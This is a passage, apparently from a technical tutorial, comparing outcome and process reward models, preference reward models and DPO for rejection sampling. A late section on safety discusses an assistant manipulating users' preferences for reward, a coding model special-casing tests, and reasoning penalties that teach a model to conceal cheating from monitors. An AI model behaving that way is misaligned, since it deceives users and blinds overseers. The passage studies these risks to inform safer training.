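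Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollout labels and the judge's labels put the first error at the same step. About 40 per cent of the solutions survived. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after it. With 1.5 million filtered solutions, their 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5. The drawback is that the developer has to generate continuations for every solution, including the majority that are discarded.

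Xie and colleagues' January 2026 noise-aware method corrects labels instead of discarding them. A 7-billion-parameter judge model first checks whether each successful continuation succeeded by correcting the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. For example, a continuation containing "Wait, a dozen is 12" would no longer earn the step "8 × 10 = 80" a positive label.

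Second, they train a PRM on the corrected labels and use its scores to revise them. Where a score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. With a threshold of 0.3, a step labelled 1 that the PRM scores at 0.4 gets the label 0.4. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1.

| Training on 128,000 solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
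|---|---|---|
| Raw rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Self-corrections removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Labels also revised by the PRM | 57.4 | 75.9% |

One solution in their paper wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The PRM trained on raw labels scored that step 0.89, and the final PRM scored it 0.36. Another solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. The PRM trained on raw labels scored that step 0.40, and the final PRM scored it 0.89.

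Error detection improves greatly, but from a low base, and the final best-of-8 accuracy only equals that of majority voting (75.8 per cent). Xie and colleagues justify the second stage by arguing that few errors remain after the first, so if the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is probably wrong. This premise is doubtful, because in their own audit the first stage raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5 to 69.3 per cent for the completer they used. Revision evidently helped anyway, perhaps because many of the remaining errors were random and averaged out in training. If a completer makes the same kind of mistake every time, the PRM will learn that mistake too, and the wrong labels won't be revised.

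### Step scores without step labels

An ORM that predicts the chance of success after every step already gives a rough signal about each step. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) turns these predictions into step labels. If the predicted chance of success falls by at least half from one step to the next, such as from 0.8 to 0.3, the method labels the new step and everything after it as wrong. On arithmetic mistakes, which a program can identify exactly, 85 per cent of the flagged steps were wrong, and the method caught 90 per cent of the mistakes. It avoids sampling continuations from each step, but it assumes that the ORM's prediction falls as soon as a mistake occurs, and arithmetic mistakes are probably the easiest case.

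*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers several other ways to avoid step labels, including FreePRM, which derives provisional labels for the steps from whether the final answer was correct. The most influential approach changes the form of the ORM so that its score splits into steps by itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues call the result an **implicit PRM**. The scorer is a language model π, trained from a starting model π₀, and its score for a completion y is

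score(y) = β ln [π(y)/π₀(y)].

Training uses only outcome labels, for example with this score in the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Because log-probabilities add over tokens, each step's reward is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If three steps contribute 0.2, 0.3 and −1.0, the completion scores −0.5, and the third step probably contains the error.

The running total also has a meaning. Take the first t steps of a solution and draw continuations from π₀. The average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the finished completions equals the ratio for the first t steps alone, because π's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. Therefore

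total after step t = β ln (average of e^(score(y)/β) over continuations from π₀).

The total is a kind of average of the final scores that rollouts would have produced, but computing it requires no rollouts. It lies between the plain average (a soft estimate), which it approaches when β is large, and the maximum (a hard estimate), which it approaches when β is small.

This removes the need for step labelling. Adding step labels from rollouts did not improve results further in the experiments. Scoring takes about twice the compute, because both π and π₀ have to process each completion, but leaving out π₀ reduced accuracy only slightly when the scorer started from a model with preference training.

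The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it ensures only that the step scores are consistent with the learned final score. Whether the step scores locate mistakes depends on what the scorer learned from the outcomes. In tests by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, two public implicit PRMs had F1 scores of about 31 on ProcessBench, below the 40.1 of a PRM trained on rollout labels, though the training data also differed.

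PRIME uses implicit process rewards during reinforcement learning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it derives these rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest completions. This removes the separate labelling stage and reduces the risk that the reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. But PRIME needs a checker throughout training, which requires known answers or tests.

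*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduced **conditional reward models**, which use the chain rule of probability to link step rewards to the outcome. The model predicts hₜ, the chance that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The chance that the whole solution succeeds is the product of (1 − hₜ) over all steps, and the reward for step t is ln(1 − hₜ). If h is 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 for three steps, the solution has a 44 per cent chance of success. The step rewards are −0.02, −0.11 and −0.69, which add up to ln 0.44. The scores mean the same thing for every prompt, so a developer can compare completions across prompts. Adding unnecessary steps cannot raise the total, because no step reward is above zero.

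Two of the three terms in the training loss need only outcome labels. The third needs the position of the first wrong step, which the researchers took from the *Math-Shepherd* rollout labels. They also tested the effect of using fewer of these labels by selecting among completions for 500 MATH problems.

| Share of first-error labels used | Best-of-8 accuracy | Best-of-128 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
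| None | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| All | 53.0% | 56.6% |

With outcome labels alone, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew and ended below the 44.8 per cent of majority voting. Conditional reward models therefore remove the need for most step labels, but not all. They also assume that a solution never recovers from a wrong state. The estimated chance of success can only fall from step to step, so a model that makes a mistake and corrects it never regains the lost score.

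## Choosing between outcome and process reward models

A PRM needs step labels, which take far more human work or computation to produce than outcome labels. Whether they are worth it depends partly on what the scorer is for. A developer who needs only correct final answers and one who also needs sound reasoning could reasonably make different choices from the same experiment.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

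Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured final-answer error, the share of all problems answered incorrectly, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step in the solution. To measure trace error, annotators checked 200 correctly answered problems for each of ten systems.

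The ORM was trained on 96 checker-labelled completions for each of about 7,100 problems. The PRM started from the ORM's weights and was then trained on only 1,560 solutions that people had labelled step by step.

At test time, each system drew 96 completions per problem. It then took either a majority vote or a vote weighted by the scorer.

| Policy trained on | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
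|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own correct solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own correct solutions | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own solutions with the highest ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two rows have almost the same final-answer error, but the policy trained on its own correct solutions made many more reasoning mistakes. In one solution, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks for two days. Replacing the ORM with the PRM made little difference to either measure.

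The last two rows matter most for rejection sampling, because both policies learned from completions they had generated themselves. Selecting the training data by ORM score instead of by checker reduced trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. But the size of this effect is uncertain, because annotators often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both annotators marked it wrong, trace error is 2.1 per cent with the checker and 2.6 per cent with the ORM, so the ORM's advantage disappears.

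An ORM could improve reasoning because it had learned more about individual steps than its labels contained. Its predictions after each step matched human step labels 85 per cent of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on 77 per cent. Part of this gap is unavoidable. After a correct second step, no scorer can reliably predict that the solution will go wrong at step five, so a sensible prediction will often disagree with an outcome label of 0. Uesato and colleagues also suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold in subjects where bad reasoning often leads to a right answer.

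Either scorer can also help a developer decide which prompts to leave out. When the system declined to answer the 30 per cent of problems with the lowest scores, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. Error fell by a factor of about five with either scorer for the policy trained on human solutions, but by a factor of only three for the policy trained on its own correct solutions.

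### A clear lead for PRMs on harder mathematics

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported a large advantage for PRMs on the harder problems in MATH. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into the training set and kept 500 for testing.

In the main experiment, both reward models started from GPT-4 and ranked up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The PRM's top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions.

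This comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels because the two models' training data also differed in other ways. The ORM was trained on more than ten times as many solutions, but these were random samples, while the PRM's were mostly convincing wrong solutions chosen for labelling. The ORM's labels also included false positives because they came from a checker.

The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison using much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three scorers on the same solutions. The first learned from step labels, the second from a single label for the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer. The large PRM, rather than annotators, supplied the first two kinds of label.

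Training on step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Training the ORM on verdicts from the large PRM, which could reject a right answer with bad reasoning, worked noticeably better than training it on answer checks. False positives from answer checks therefore explain part of the ORM's weakness on MATH. The rest comes from the fact that outcome labels don't identify where a solution went wrong.

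Outcome labels don't show where a solution first goes wrong, and this information is more useful on hard problems. If 90 per cent of solutions are wrong, the label "wrong" carries only 0.15 bits of information. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its position adds 3.3 bits.

The controlled experiment has limits too. Another model produced its labels, one fixed model wrote all the solutions, and the researchers judged the scorers only by the final answers they selected. The researchers did not train a policy with either scorer, so the result supports using PRMs to choose completions but does not show how well they work as rewards.

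The two studies probably conflict less than they seem to. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the results at different dataset sizes suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made.

The large reward models were also used to choose among 100 solutions to each question from recent American school and competition exams, which were too new to have appeared in the pretraining data.

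| Exam | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The process reward model was best on all four test sets, but the outcome reward model beat majority voting only on the competition problems, which most resemble its training data. Each AP exam had only 45 or 60 questions, so the differences on any one exam are uncertain.

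### Fourteen subjects and four kinds of scorer

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested whether the PRM's advantage extends beyond mathematics. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both the ORM and the PRM from the same starting models. Their generative PRM writes out its check of a solution step by step and stops at the first mistake.

With PRM800K as training data, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as in the earlier work. Both generative scorers beat both discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. So even in mathematics, the PRM had an advantage only among scorers that output a number directly.

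The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. On completions from five language models, the discriminative PRM and ORM performed about equally. The generative PRM scored lower, and the generative ORM scored highest overall without doing notably worse in any subject. It also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat the generative PRM with completions from one model and matched it with those from another.

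The two tests differed in how the steps were labelled as well as in subject. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, whereas Llama 3.1 70B labelled those for MMLU-Pro. The PRM's advantage may have disappeared because the subjects were different, because the labels were worse, or both. Lee and colleagues investigated three possible causes.

Most PRM training assumes that a solution cannot recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. In a set of human-labelled mathematics solutions, Lee and colleagues found that 15.3 per cent had at least one wrong step but a correct final answer. PRMs were particularly bad at recognising that these solutions had the right answer, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. ORMs did better. Their performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so they were not simply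 relying on memorised answers.

This test groups together two kinds of solutions that contain mistakes but reach the right answer. Some correct their mistakes, and a PRM that rejects them has failed. Others reach the answer by luck or through errors that cancel out, and rejecting these is often the reason for using a PRM. The result therefore counts against PRMs if the developer wants correct answers, but much less if the developer wants sound reasoning.

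Multiplying a process reward model's step scores penalises long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 after 10 steps and 0.36 after 50. Lee and colleagues used the lowest step score instead, but this penalises them too. If the model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct steps, independently of one another, a flawless 50-step solution has a 36 per cent chance of passing.

Under certain assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale provably grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. The ORM result assumes that the variance of the ORM's error is limited, so it does not prove that a real ORM remains accurate on long completions. In experiments, however, PRMs did lose more accuracy than ORMs as completions got longer.

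A comparison across subjects gives weaker support. The correlation between average length and improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 could easily arise by chance, so only the generative PRM's result is clear.

Randomly flipping some of the step labels in PRM800K made the discriminative PRM much worse. The generative PRM was more robust, but it had a different problem on MMLU-Pro. Its training set included a written check only if the verdicts agreed with the step labels up to the first mistake, and checks of long completions seldom passed this filter. That left 94,156 checks, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM, and they covered shorter completions than those in the test. Cleaner labels and a looser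 filter each let more checks through, but neither improved the results, so it remains unproven that the filtering hurt performance.

The scorers also differ greatly in speed. The generative ones wrote ten checks per completion.

| Scorer | Seconds per completion | Time for one million completions |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM or PRM | 0.0005 | 8 minutes |
| Generative PRM | 0.0306 | 8.5 hours |
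| Generative ORM | 0.0571 | 16 hours |

Using a discriminative ORM to pick the best four of every 32 completions first cuts the generative ORM's running time from 16 hours to about two. Generative scorers also need less training data. When Lee and colleagues trained scorers on one subject at a time, the discriminative ones lost much of their accuracy, while the generative ones lost little.

### How much more data outcome labels need

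Theoretical papers disagree about how much worse outcome labels are than step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the disadvantage need not be large when each completion in a fixed dataset has a known total reward equal to the sum of unknown step rewards. A developer can fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the known totals, then use those step rewards as if they had been in the data. The extra data this requires grows only polynomially with the number of steps, provided that the dataset has good coverage.

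**Coverage** compares how often the new policy and the policy that produced the data make the same choices. Suppose the old policy makes the right choice half the time at each step of a 20-step task, and the new one does so 90 per cent of the time. The new policy is 1.8 times as likely to make the right choice at any one step, but 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, times as likely to get all 20 right. Jia and colleagues proved that learning from outcomes need only depend on the ratio for single steps, whereas earlier analyses suggested that it depends on the ratio for whole sequences.

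The two ratios differ greatly if the situation at each step is the same whatever came before. Language models are a less favourable case, because if the situation includes all the text written so far, the last step occurs only with the whole completion before it, and the two ratios are equal. The result is therefore most useful when many different texts count as the same situation, for example when two derivations arrive at the same equation.

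Polynomial growth can also require a lot of data. In their bound, doubling the number of steps takes eight times as much data to guarantee the same accuracy, even if coverage stays the same. Their step rewards also don't necessarily mark mistakes. If the only reward is a 1 for a correct final answer, a function that gives zero to every step except the last fits perfectly but can't locate the first error.

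A PRM trained on rollouts estimates the chance of success after each step, but using that estimate directly as the reward can produce a worse policy. A solution whose estimate stays at 0.9 for ten steps receives a total reward of 9, while one that finishes in three such steps receives only 2.7, so padding a solution increases its reward. Jia and colleagues also prove that using a step's **advantage**, the amount by which it raises or lowers the expected chance of success, avoids this problem.

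Three works from 2026 found larger gaps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, compares how many labelled examples a scorer needs when trained on outcome labels and on step labels. For solutions with n steps, training on outcome labels takes about n/ln n times as many examples, which is 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The gap exists only if different ways of reasoning can produce the same answers. On MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8, close to the predicted 5.4.

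This agrees with Jia and colleagues' result, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n. At a ratio of about 5, step labels save money if labelling a solution's steps costs less than roughly five times as much as labelling its outcome. Human labels may meet that condition when no program can check the answer. Labels from rollouts usually will not, because they need dozens of extra generations per solution.

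Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, was much more pessimistic about early steps. In Emadi's model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early one, leaving only a share η of the signal. With N examples and an initial signal of strength s, outcomes can be used to judge a step only if it is within about ln(Ns)/ln(1/η) steps of the end. For 10,000 examples, a signal of 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is 47 steps. Doubling the data adds only about four more.

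If this model holds, a developer does not need to label every step. A label partway through a solution makes the steps just before it easier to judge, and evenly spaced labels work best when the signal fades at a constant rate.

Emadi's model probably overstates the difficulty for language models. In it, outcomes are the only evidence about whether a step was correct, but a pretrained language model has already learned that a dozen is 12 and can use that to judge a step. This may be another reason the ORM built by Uesato and colleagues agreed so well with human step labels.

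*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) counts how many scored completions a policy needs to learn. It studies a simplified language model in which every prompt has exactly one correct completion. If the starting model produces that completion with probability α, the number of outcome scores required grows with 1/α, much like the number of draws in rejection sampling. If the starting model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with completion length. For example, with 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible completions. Scoring each step for whether the solution is still correct reduces the search to about 200 guesses.

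They point out that this does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because learning a reward function from existing data can be efficient even when finding a correct completion is not. Their step scorer is also never wrong, so a real PRM would have a smaller advantage.

| Work | What the result counts | Disadvantage of outcome labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Completions in a fixed dataset | At most polynomial in length | Good coverage of each step |
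| Guo | Labelled examples for training a scorer | About n/ln n | Different reasoning can give the same answers |
| Emadi | Outcomes needed to judge an early step | Exponential in the distance from the end | Later steps blur the signal |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | Completions scored while training a policy | Exponential in length | The starting model almost never succeeds |

For rejection sampling, these results support using outcome labels on prompts the policy sometimes solves. Step feedback matters most on long prompts the policy almost never solves, but rejection sampling with a checker gets no training data from those anyway.

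### Using step scores only where the checker supports them

When a checker is available, a developer can combine its reliable check of the answer with a PRM's less reliable scores for the steps. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) gives an example in which the answer alone is misleading. A puzzle asks how many weighings it takes to find one counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model first weighs the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which is useless because the two sides should differ anyway, but it still gets the correct answer of two.

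The PROF method uses the PRM as a filter during reinforcement learning. It draws more completions than it needs and separates them into correct and incorrect groups. It keeps the correct completions with the highest average step scores, along with incorrect completions chosen either at random or for having the lowest step scores. It then trains on a balanced mix of the two groups, with rewards based only on the final answer.

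In a sample of about 2,000 completions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude judged that 26.3 per cent of the correct ones contained flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the correct completions that a process reward model scored lowest removed 65.9 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with about 50 per cent if half were discarded at random. The flawed share fell only from 26 to 18 per cent, and the filter discarded about two sound completions for every flawed one.

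PROF still improved final accuracy by more than 4 per cent over methods that add step scores to the reward, according to Ye and colleagues. The filter for correct completions also works unchanged in rejection sampling. It is a reasonable choice when correct completions are plentiful, but hard prompts yield too few of them to discard half.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), by contrast, uses the PRM only when every completion for a prompt is wrong. GRPO compares completions for the same prompt, so the reward gives it no training signal in that case. This happened on 46 per cent of MATH prompts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On such prompts, VeriGate rewards each step according to the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones, relative to the other completions.

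| Reward | Average on six tests, 1.5B model | Average on six tests, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM only, one score per completion | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The gains over the checker alone are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from one test, the AMC competition. More importantly, the smaller model did badly when the PRM replaced the checker. On a set of hard prompts, a model trained this way scored 0.51 on the PRM used in training but only 0.03 on a different PRM, and almost none of its answers were correct. VeriGate scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively.

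VeriGate is harder to adapt to rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning can reward the good steps in a failed solution, but SFT on the whole solution would also teach the model the wrong answer. A developer could train only on the steps before the first low-scoring one, though the work on these two methods doesn't test that.

Step rewards work better when their source is more reliable than a learned scorer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K using GRPO. Their process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times its length. They varied how much of the total reward came from the steps. The last column gives the share of solutions with logically sound reasoning, measured on 45 questions.

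| Reward | Test accuracy | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps instead of final answers raised accuracy by ten percentage points, a large gain for such a small model. But the process reward used complete worked solutions, while the outcome reward used only the final number. The experiment therefore measures the value of that extra information and does not predict how well a learned process reward model would perform.

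The abstract reports that process rewards also improved the reasoning, but in the detailed results, the steps-only model's reasoning was sound less often than that of the model rewarded for answers. The steps-only model also wrote longer solutions, which often contradicted themselves. Making the final answer 10 per cent of the reward gave much better reasoning at almost the same accuracy. The sample is small, but the gap between 10 and 27 sound solutions out of 45 is too large to attribute to chance.

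### The safety argument for rewarding approved reasoning

The choice of reward also affects what a model learns to do when nobody can easily check the result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* argues that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people have approved. An outcome is only a stand-in for good behaviour, and a model may achieve it in a way nobody wanted.

Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction, which could earn more reward by gradually steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, later changes in their preferences do not affect the reward for that action. Manipulation remains possible, but training no longer favours it as a way to earn higher ratings later.

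This protection depends on people understanding the actions they rate. A developer can judge a computer chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Process supervision may also rule out good strategies that the raters do not understand.

Safer methods often reduce performance, which discourages developers from using them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* argues that process supervision is an exception, because it also gave better results on MATH. The findings of Lee and colleagues suggest that this improvement may not extend to other subjects. Uesato and colleagues also point out that wrong steps usually spoil a mathematical answer, whereas manipulation can improve a satisfaction rating. Outcome rewards are therefore likely to encourage good reasoning more in mathematics than elsewhere, which makes mathematics an easy test of the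 safety argument.

The main objection is that rewarding or penalising a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Uesato and colleagues caution that the reasoning a model writes may not match the computation that produces its answer. Ye and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which reasoning models often did not mention considerations that had influenced their behaviour. If training penalises a coding model for writing that it will special-case a test, the model may stop special-casing tests, or it may keep doing so without mentioning it. A PRM that reads only the reasoning gives both cases the same score, and in the second case a person monitoring the reasoning can no longer catch the cheating.

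VeriGate's experiments offer indirect support. Training directly on a PRM's scores produced reasoning that scored much higher on that PRM but was no more correct. This is evidence that the model wrote its reasoning to score well, but not that it concealed anything, since a model solving mathematics problems has little to conceal.

The risk depends on what the labels penalise. Marking "8 × 10 = 80" as the wrong calculation for a dozen cookies encourages better arithmetic. Penalising statements of bad intent is much more likely to teach the model to hide that intent. Selecting training data with a PRM creates the same kind of pressure as using the PRM for rewards, though it is probably weaker because each round selects from completions the model already produces. A developer who wants to monitor a model through its reasoning should therefore keep at least one check, such as a human audit or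 a separate scorer, out of both selection and training.

### Which scorer to use

For most rejection sampling, the choice of reward model depends first on whether a program can check the answers to the training prompts. If so, a learned scorer is useful only for improving the reasoning. Otherwise, the choice between an outcome and a process reward model depends mainly on the length of the completions and the quality of the step labels.

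The table gives a starting point. "On other prompts only" means that a developer has an answer key for enough similar problems to train a scorer, but not for the prompts to be scored. When two rows fit, the developer should train both scorers on a small scale and compare them on new prompts. If the reasoning matters, the comparison should include how well each scorer finds wrong steps.

| Can a program check the answer? | Completions | Step labels | Budget | Recommended scorer |
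|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and only the answer matters | Any length | Not needed | Any | Checker alone |
| Yes, but the reasoning matters too | Short or medium | Reliable | Enough to discard many correct completions | Checker, then a PRM to remove the weakest correct completions |
| On other prompts only | Short, mathematical | From people, or carefully filtered | Little compute for scoring | Discriminative PRM |
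| On other prompts only | Long, or with frequent self-correction | Noisy or none | Little compute for scoring | Discriminative ORM |
| On other prompts only | Long, or from many subjects | Noisy or none | Ample compute for scoring | Generative ORM, if necessary only for the best few completions per prompt |
| No, but people can judge the steps | Short enough to read closely | From people | Ample money for annotation | PRM, with regular human audits |
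| No, and people can judge only the overall quality | Any length | None | Moderate money for annotation | Preference reward model |

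## Choosing between correctness labels and preference comparisons

Many requests have no answer key. A developer cannot write a rule that decides whether a condolence letter is correct, but a person can usually say which of two letters is better. Preference comparisons therefore let developers use rejection sampling on almost any prompt. However, they take more work to collect than answer checks, and people often disagree about which response is better.

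### How comparisons become scores

To collect preferences, a developer typically draws two completions per prompt from an SFT model and asks an annotator to pick the better one. Annotators can also rank a longer list. Lambert describes how OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine completions per prompt for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap so much that shuffling them through the dataset made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI put all of a prompt's pairs in one batch and averaged their losses.

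The Bradley–Terry model converts pairwise preferences into scores by assuming that each completion has a single strength. Suppose annotators prefer X to Y in eight of ten comparisons, and Y to Z in six of ten. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and the score differences are the natural logarithms of these odds, 1.39 and 0.41. If Z scores 0, then Y scores 0.41 and X scores 1.79. The model therefore predicts odds of 6 to 1, or an 86 per cent chance, that an annotator prefers X to Z, although nobody compared them. If most annotators preferred Z to X, no set of scores could fit all three results.

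Most datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the developer trains a network to predict the scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the completion. If r₁ is the score of the chosen completion and r₂ the score of the rejected one, the loss is

L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the network scores two letters 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so it predicts a 69 per cent chance that the annotator prefers the first. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator prefers the first and 1.17 if the annotator prefers the second. Training then raises the preferred letter's score and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each score is the probability the network gave to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

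Some annotators also record how much better the chosen completion is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference, so clear preferences required a larger gap. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

### Why a threshold can mislead

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* why preference scores are not comparable across prompts. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict exactly the same preferences.

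The next table shows two reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well. Model 2 adds 3 to every score for the second prompt.

| | Prompt 1, completions A and B | Prompt 2, completions C and D | Kept with a threshold of 0 | Best per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0, 1.0 | −0.5, −1.5 | A, B | A, C |
| Model 2 | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.5, 1.5 | A, B, C, D | A, C |

Preference comparisons between completions of the same prompt don't determine that prompt's overall reward level. Shifting all of a prompt's rewards by the same amount can change which completions pass a fixed threshold, but the best completion stays the same. Real reward models are less arbitrary than this, because a network tends to give similar prompts similar levels, but those levels may reflect the topic or the usual length of a reply as much as its quality. An outcome reward model (ORM) does not have this problem,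 because each completion in its training data is labeled correct or incorrect on its own.

A developer can set the zero point by hand. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work shifted the scores so that they averaged zero for each prompt. Liu and colleagues compare each completion with a random draw from the SFT model and use the log-odds of winning as its score, so a completion with a 75 per cent chance of winning scores ln 3, or 1.10. Under either rule, a positive score means that a reply is better than the model's usual one, so the reply can still be bad if the model handles that prompt badly.

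### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that maximises expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. As the first section explained, it has the form

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

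r(y) = β ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

Z is a sum over all possible completions, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for every completion of a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences. Substituting this expression for the two scores makes Z cancel:

L(DPO) = −ln σ(β ln [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β ln [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)]),

where y₁ is the chosen completion and y₂ the rejected one. The missing zero that spoils thresholds is thus what makes DPO possible.

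Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen completion by 3 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. The difference between these changes is 8 nats, which multiplied by β gives 0.8, and the loss is 0.37. The loss would be the same if both log-probabilities had fallen, the chosen one by 2 nats and the rejected one by 10. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the chosen completion less likely.

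*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if β is 1 and the rejected completions are ordinary draws from the reference model, DPO's ideal solution is the distribution of the chosen completions, which is also the target of SFT on those completions. The two methods have different targets at the smaller values of β that developers normally use. If a completion is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, DPO's ideal solution multiplies its weight by 2 when β is 1, but by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, when β is 0.1. The same pairs, including any mislabeled ones, move the policy much further at the smaller β.

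### Building pairs from best-of-n

Developers can also use the completions they draw for rejection sampling to build preference pairs for DPO. With a preference reward model, they usually draw about five completions per prompt and take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

Drawing more completions per prompt does not reliably help. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number from 5 to 200 for four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results fluctuated or got worse. They then drew 200 completions per prompt and marked seven points in the scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points, which gave 84 policies.

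The best rejected completion was generally the one two standard deviations below the mean reward. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with the completion two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. This was about three points higher than the usual method of pairing the highest- and lowest-reward completions. When the rejected completion was too close to the chosen one, at one standard deviation above the mean rather than two below, the win rate was only 34.6 per cent.

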